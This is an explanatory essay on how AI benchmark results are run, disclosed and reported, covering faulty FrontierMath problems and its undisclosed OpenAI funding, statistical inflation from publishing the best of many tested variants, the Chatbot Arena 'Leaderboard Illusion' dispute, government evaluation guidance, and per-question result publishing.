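On the first test, the model solved only half of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 (145 of 290), but the audit left at most 172 of them unchanged. If all 145 correct answers were to unchanged problems, the model solved at least 84% of those unchanged problems. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives at least 58%. Both figures are close to the scores after the audit, so faulty problems can account for almost the entire difference between the first scores and the later ones, provided that the two tests used similar settings.

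Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models but their order stayed similar. This would be expected if most of the faulty problems were ones that every model got wrong. Such problems also shrink the gaps between models' scores. If 42% of the questions are unanswerable, a 20-point difference on the sound questions becomes a difference of less than 12 points on the whole test. The first version of FrontierMath was therefore still useful for ranking models, but it was a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do.

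One of the published problems contained a mistake in the question itself. Several models correctly answered the question as written, giving 281718171540, but the scoring software marked them wrong. When several models independently give the same "wrong" answer, testers should check the answer key before drawing conclusions about the models. Agreement is an easy way to find suspicious questions, though it doesn't prove the key is wrong, because models can share a mistake.

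### What to report with a failure

A credible report of a failure starts with evidence that the task can be solved. For puzzles, this evidence is a program that finds a solution to every case. For written questions, someone other than the writer should have solved each question without seeing the answer, and people should have reviewed the questions that every model failed.

Human results show whether the task is a fair test of reasoning. Few people could write out 255 moves of Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that the rest can't reason. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles. People in such a comparison should have the same instructions, tools and way of answering as the model.

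*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports a looser comparison, from the second round of First Proof. Mathematicians had solved all ten problems and the best system solved only six, but the human solutions came from different experts, each working on a problem from their own research. The systems fell short of what the specialists could do as a group, though the result doesn't show that any one mathematician would have solved more than six.

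A report also needs to show that a larger computing budget would not have raised the score, ideally by increasing the budget until the score stops improving. Epoch AI increased its token limit for FrontierMath tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were exceeding the old one. Even when a larger budget no longer raises the score, a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of earlier text may be holding it down, as McFadyen and colleagues point out.

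The number of attempts limits how strong a claim a low score can support. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 13%. It is accurate to say that the model never succeeded in 25 attempts, but claiming that it cannot solve the puzzle requires many more attempts or an explanation of why success is impossible.

The report should name the exact model version and the date of the test, because later models may solve problems that earlier ones could not. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, no model had solved 28 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, although up to 19 of those were probably faulty. According to Epoch AI's model comparison page *GPT-5.2*, the best score on the corrected Tier 4 has since reached 100%.

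## Who should report results, and what must they disclose?

A developer that announces a new model has usually chosen the tests, run them and decided which results to publish. The published scores can all be accurate and still mislead readers if the developer selected them after seeing all the results.

A developer can report selectively by running many benchmarks and publishing only the largest gains, or by leaving out the rival that scored highest. It can also repeat a test until it gets a good run, or test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on any of 20 unrelated benchmarks. The chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain is still about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). If the developer publishes only that benchmark, readers will wrongly conclude that the new model is better, even though the error bars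 are correct.

### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests n variants of a model that are all equally good. Each variant's score is the same true level plus its own random error, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance that all n errors stay below z standard errors is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single one does. The expected error of the highest score, in standard errors, is therefore

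E(best of n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of z.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 variants does so is 46%. In the earlier example of a 30-question test, random slips give a single run a standard error of 7.5 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 15 points above their average on those questions. The developer can remove this excess by rerunning the chosen variant and publishing only the new result.

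### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores by assuming that a model with score R_A beats one with score R_B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

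A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%. The votes measure what people prefer rather than reasoning, but the same kind of selection can inflate a score on any benchmark.

The study analyzed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test unreleased variants under false names and publish a score only for the model they later released. In the first three months of 2025, Meta tested 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories.

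They couldn't see the hidden variants' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Instead they ran a small experiment in which they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between those scores. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because noise gives an advantage to a company that makes many attempts. If the published intervals of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. Two copies of one model will then typically differ by 12 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 copies will score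 about 22 points too high.

Arena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena objects that their simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. A gain near 100 points would require variants that differ a good deal in quality, and choosing the best one would then be a real improvement, at least by voters' judgment.

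Votes cast after the release shrink the bias but, contrary to another of Arena's claims, don't remove it while the old votes still count. If a variant had 2,000 votes when the company chose it and gets 2,000 more afterwards, half the excess remains. Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company tested more than 10 models in parallel. A company could test 10 variants without triggering the label, and the best of 10 equally good variants already scores 1.5 standard errors too high.

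Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. Arena says the study reported an 8.8% share for open models when the true figure is 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%), and together these make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. But it promised that a future version of the policy would say explicitly that all companies may test several variants, so the earlier version was probably unclear about this.

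The study acknowledges that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and so has a stake in the matter. Its main recommendation is that the site permanently publish every variant's score and cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. This recommendation doesn't depend on who is right about the number of points. The software developer Willison thought Arena's first response skipped over the central problem, that companies can quietly withdraw the scores they don't like. If all 27 scores were public, readers could correct for the selection themselves.

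Companies that train on data from a leaderboard may gain more than companies that only select. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard itself. It does suggest that a company can improve at this kind of test without improving as much elsewhere. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) links to the study to support its statement that AI evaluations are easy to game.

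### Who paid for FrontierMath

The owner of a benchmark can also have its own interests. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as an independent test of advanced mathematics. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had reached 2%. Epoch AI added a note to its paper that OpenAI had supported the work only after that announcement.

In January 2025, after complaints from people who had followed the project, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the questions and solutions. The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until about when o3 was announced. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI said that it should have pressed harder for the right to tell them, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

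The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The gap between this score and OpenAI's is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computation. It also noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December 2024, said that the version released in April was different from the one it had tested.

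These explanations are enough to account for the gap, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But disclosure still has to come first, because readers in December saw a record score on an apparently independent test without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. The score might have been sound, but readers lacked the information they needed to judge it.

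Under the arrangement Epoch AI described in January 2025, OpenAI owns the 300 core problems and can see their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, where it sees only the questions. A much higher score on the other 250 than on the holdout set would suggest that access to the solutions had helped. For a model that solves about half the problems, however, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 15 points could be due to chance.

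### What the official guidance covers

Governments have begun to publish guidance on running and reporting such tests. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. Guidance published that July still cited the initial draft.

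That later guidance, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network consists of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, and it completed the guidance around a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* is written for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. The table compares it with NIST's draft, as described in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

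| | NIST's draft | The International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | A setting that trades cost against uncertainty | Several per question, with the number documented |
| Uncertainty | Statistical analysis that covers both the model's randomness and the choice of questions | Standard errors or intervals with every result |
| Test set-up | Document the settings | Record the model version, provider, prompts, code and sampling settings |
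| Results for each question | Consider publishing them | Keep full logs |
| Transcripts | Publishing them is an "emerging practice" | Keep them and read them, especially for failed runs |
| What the result means | Qualify the claims | Out of scope |

The largest practical difference is between keeping records and publishing them. If a tester keeps full logs but doesn't publish them, the tester can answer questions later, but outsiders have to ask.

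Researchers at Princeton want NIST to require repeated attempts, and they object to presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability. They ran 14 models more than 500 times in total, with five attempts at each task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability included whether a model behaves the same way each time, performs consistently when a task is reworded, and predicts its own likely failures. They also found that errors in one benchmark's answer key had made models look overconfident, because confident correct answers were marked wrong.

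The International Network describes preregistration as best practice for avoiding selective reporting. Testers write down and approve their experiments, and draft the report of results, before they start work on the model. The Network also tells testers to record every setting they tried and discarded, and to adjust prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test.

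Reserving 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final score doesn't work for small tests. On a 30-question exam, that leaves six to nine questions, which gives a standard error of 17 to 20 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. On a 500-question test, the standard error would be 4 to 5 points. According to a footnote, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and what matters is the absolute number of questions.

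Another recommendation is that testers use their exploratory questions to check that results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores, and investigate large discrepancies. This is meant to catch faults such as a badly configured model, but it could work against independence. The suggested exploratory set has only two to five questions, far too few to confirm or contradict a published score. And a tester who looks for mistakes only when the results disagree with the developer's will tend to agree with the developer. Testers could avoid this by applying the same checks to results that agree.

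The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. The International Network notes that an appendix to this chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if a fault in the test did not produce its result, external validity if the result holds under other conditions, and reproducibility if someone else can repeat it and get a consistent result. These standards are demanding, but the chapter is about large-scale risks, such as help with building weapons, so a company that publishes a mathematics score in a launch announcement does not have to meet them.

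None of this guidance establishes when a score is evidence of reasoning. NIST comes closest with its practice on qualifying claims. The EU code's requirement of external validity is also relevant because it concerns whether success extends beyond the test. The International Network asks testers to define in advance what they want to measure and to justify their choice of benchmark, but its document doesn't cover what they can conclude from the score. A tester could follow it fully and still write that a score of 90% proves that the model can reason.

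### What developers and benchmark papers publish

Practice falls well short of the guidance. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored 12 well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost and the kinds of failure. The four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, while the eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models in any form, and none identified the software environment fully enough for others to be sure of rebuilding it exactly.

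Ghaderi scored the papers alone and only once, so another reader might get somewhat different averages, though a complete absence of cost figures is harder to misjudge. The scores measure only disclosure, and a fully described test can still be bad. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, cites audits that found deeper faults in widely used agent benchmarks, including incomplete answer checkers, contamination and missing statistical tests.

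Companies' launch announcements add a further problem, which is that some of the benchmarks are secret. Ganhotra gives examples from three companies in 2026:

- OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them.
- Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's results on an internal coding evaluation and compared them only with its own previous model.
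- Cursor, which makes a code editor, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

Without the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's gain of 4.6 points is larger than chance would produce. By the rule of thumb from Wang's paired comparisons, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.5 points with 100 tasks, which would make the gain unremarkable, and 1.4 points with 1,000 tasks, which would make it clear. OpenAI could have settled this by reporting the number of tasks, without revealing the tasks themselves.

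Companies have a legitimate reason to build private benchmarks, since public ones end up in training data. But a benchmark does nothing to prevent selective reporting if only its owner can run it and choose which models to test. Readers who trust the company can accept the results as evidence of its own progress, but not as a comparison with anyone else's models.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose, what the owner did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but still fell short of the rule, because it did not publish its verdict on each task. Other researchers can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate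 old scores as a result.

### Publishing results question by question

The most useful thing a developer can add to an average score is a list of which questions the model got right. Suppose one model scores 60% and another 55% on the same 200 questions. With only these averages, a reader has to treat the scores as independent, which gives the 5-point gap a standard error of 4.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

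Now suppose the lists are public and the models differ on only 20 questions, of which the first model solved 15 and the second solved 5. The paired standard error is 2.2 points, so the gap is statistically significant. If they had differed on 80 questions, with the first solving 45 and the second 35, the averages would be the same but the standard error would be 4.5 points. Readers can't distinguish these cases without the lists.

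Lists of results for each question also let outsiders group related questions, drop those later found to be faulty or contaminated, and look for questions that every model fails. The questions themselves can stay unpublished, because an entry such as "question 17: wrong" would not reveal the answer to a model trained on it.

Full transcripts show whether a model looked up the answer, misread the question or reached the output limit before finishing. The Princeton researchers used them to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in a simulated customer service test, which the accuracy scores did not show. But a transcript usually contains the question and often a correct solution, so publishing it can spoil the test for every later model. Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, published by the model-sharing company Hugging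 Face, argue for openness because private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinize.

The two aims conflict less if a benchmark's owner releases different records on different terms. The owner can immediately publish whether each question was answered correctly, show full transcripts to outside reviewers who agree not to share them, and release everything when it retires the questions. MathArena's regular new editions make full release easier because an old edition loses most of its value as a test.

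### Private tests and outside testers

Private questions stay out of training data, but outsiders can't check them. The first version of FrontierMath was in use for about a year and a half before the audit exposed its mistakes. If the questions had been public, more people could have noticed the mistakes sooner.

A private test is also not completely private, because most commercial models run only on their developer's computers and a tester has to send the questions there. The developer then has the questions, even if it promises not to keep them. The answer key can stay private, so it matters who holds it.

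NIST is setting up a testing programme called AITE, in which models answer questions from data that their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that participation is voluntary and that the first phase accepts only a limited number of models and tasks. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results. As a government agency, NIST has no model to sell, which removes one source of bias, but the results will still be biased if companies enter only the models they expect to do well.

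Several leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but access may not be enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns. If an evaluator can run a model for a week, but the company chooses the settings and has the right to approve the report, the evaluator may learn little that the company did not want known. The FrontierMath contract restricted only what Epoch AI could say about its funding, and even that was enough to mislead readers. An outside report is more credible if it states who paid, who chose the tests, what the company could see beforehand and whether the company could have stopped publication.

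Independent testers may run into technical faults, as Epoch AI did with Grok 4, and developers know their own models best. It therefore makes sense for a developer to publish its results with the full set-up and for an outsider to repeat the tests. If the two scores differ, the published settings help to show why.

### What small laboratories can afford

Researchers with little money may object that only large companies could publish under these standards. Whether that is true depends on the test. At $5 per million tokens, ten runs of a 30-question exam cost $30 if each answer takes 20,000 tokens, while five attempts at each of 500 software tasks cost $62,500 if each attempt takes 5 million tokens.

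Cost is therefore a poor reason to report a single run on a mathematics exam, but a good one when testing agents. A small laboratory that can afford only one attempt per agent task should be able to publish the result with an accurate error bar and a narrower claim. The International Network leaves open which practices testers with few resources should prioritize. They could sensibly start with those that cost almost nothing: stating the number of questions, the number of runs, the settings, the token limit and all the variants tested, and publishing a file showing which answers were right and wrong.

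A cheaper way of testing could also help. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, choose questions to suit each model, as some computerised school exams do. They use the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The information that one answer gives about θ is P(1 − P), which is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of success. A question that the model would get right 95% of the time gives only 0.0475, so about five of them give as much information as one question with an even chance. The software starts with a rough estimate of ability, picks the most informative question, updates the estimate and repeats.

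Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between this measure of ability and the ordinary average score on one dataset. Both scores use the same full set of answers, so the correlation shows that the two scales agree, but not how many questions the method saves. With this method, two models may answer different questions, which loses much of the benefit of a paired comparison. A question that one model has memorized will also look easy for that model and distort its estimate.

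Truong and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of many earlier models. A small laboratory could not afford to collect those answers, but it could use this method if the larger companies had published their results for each question.
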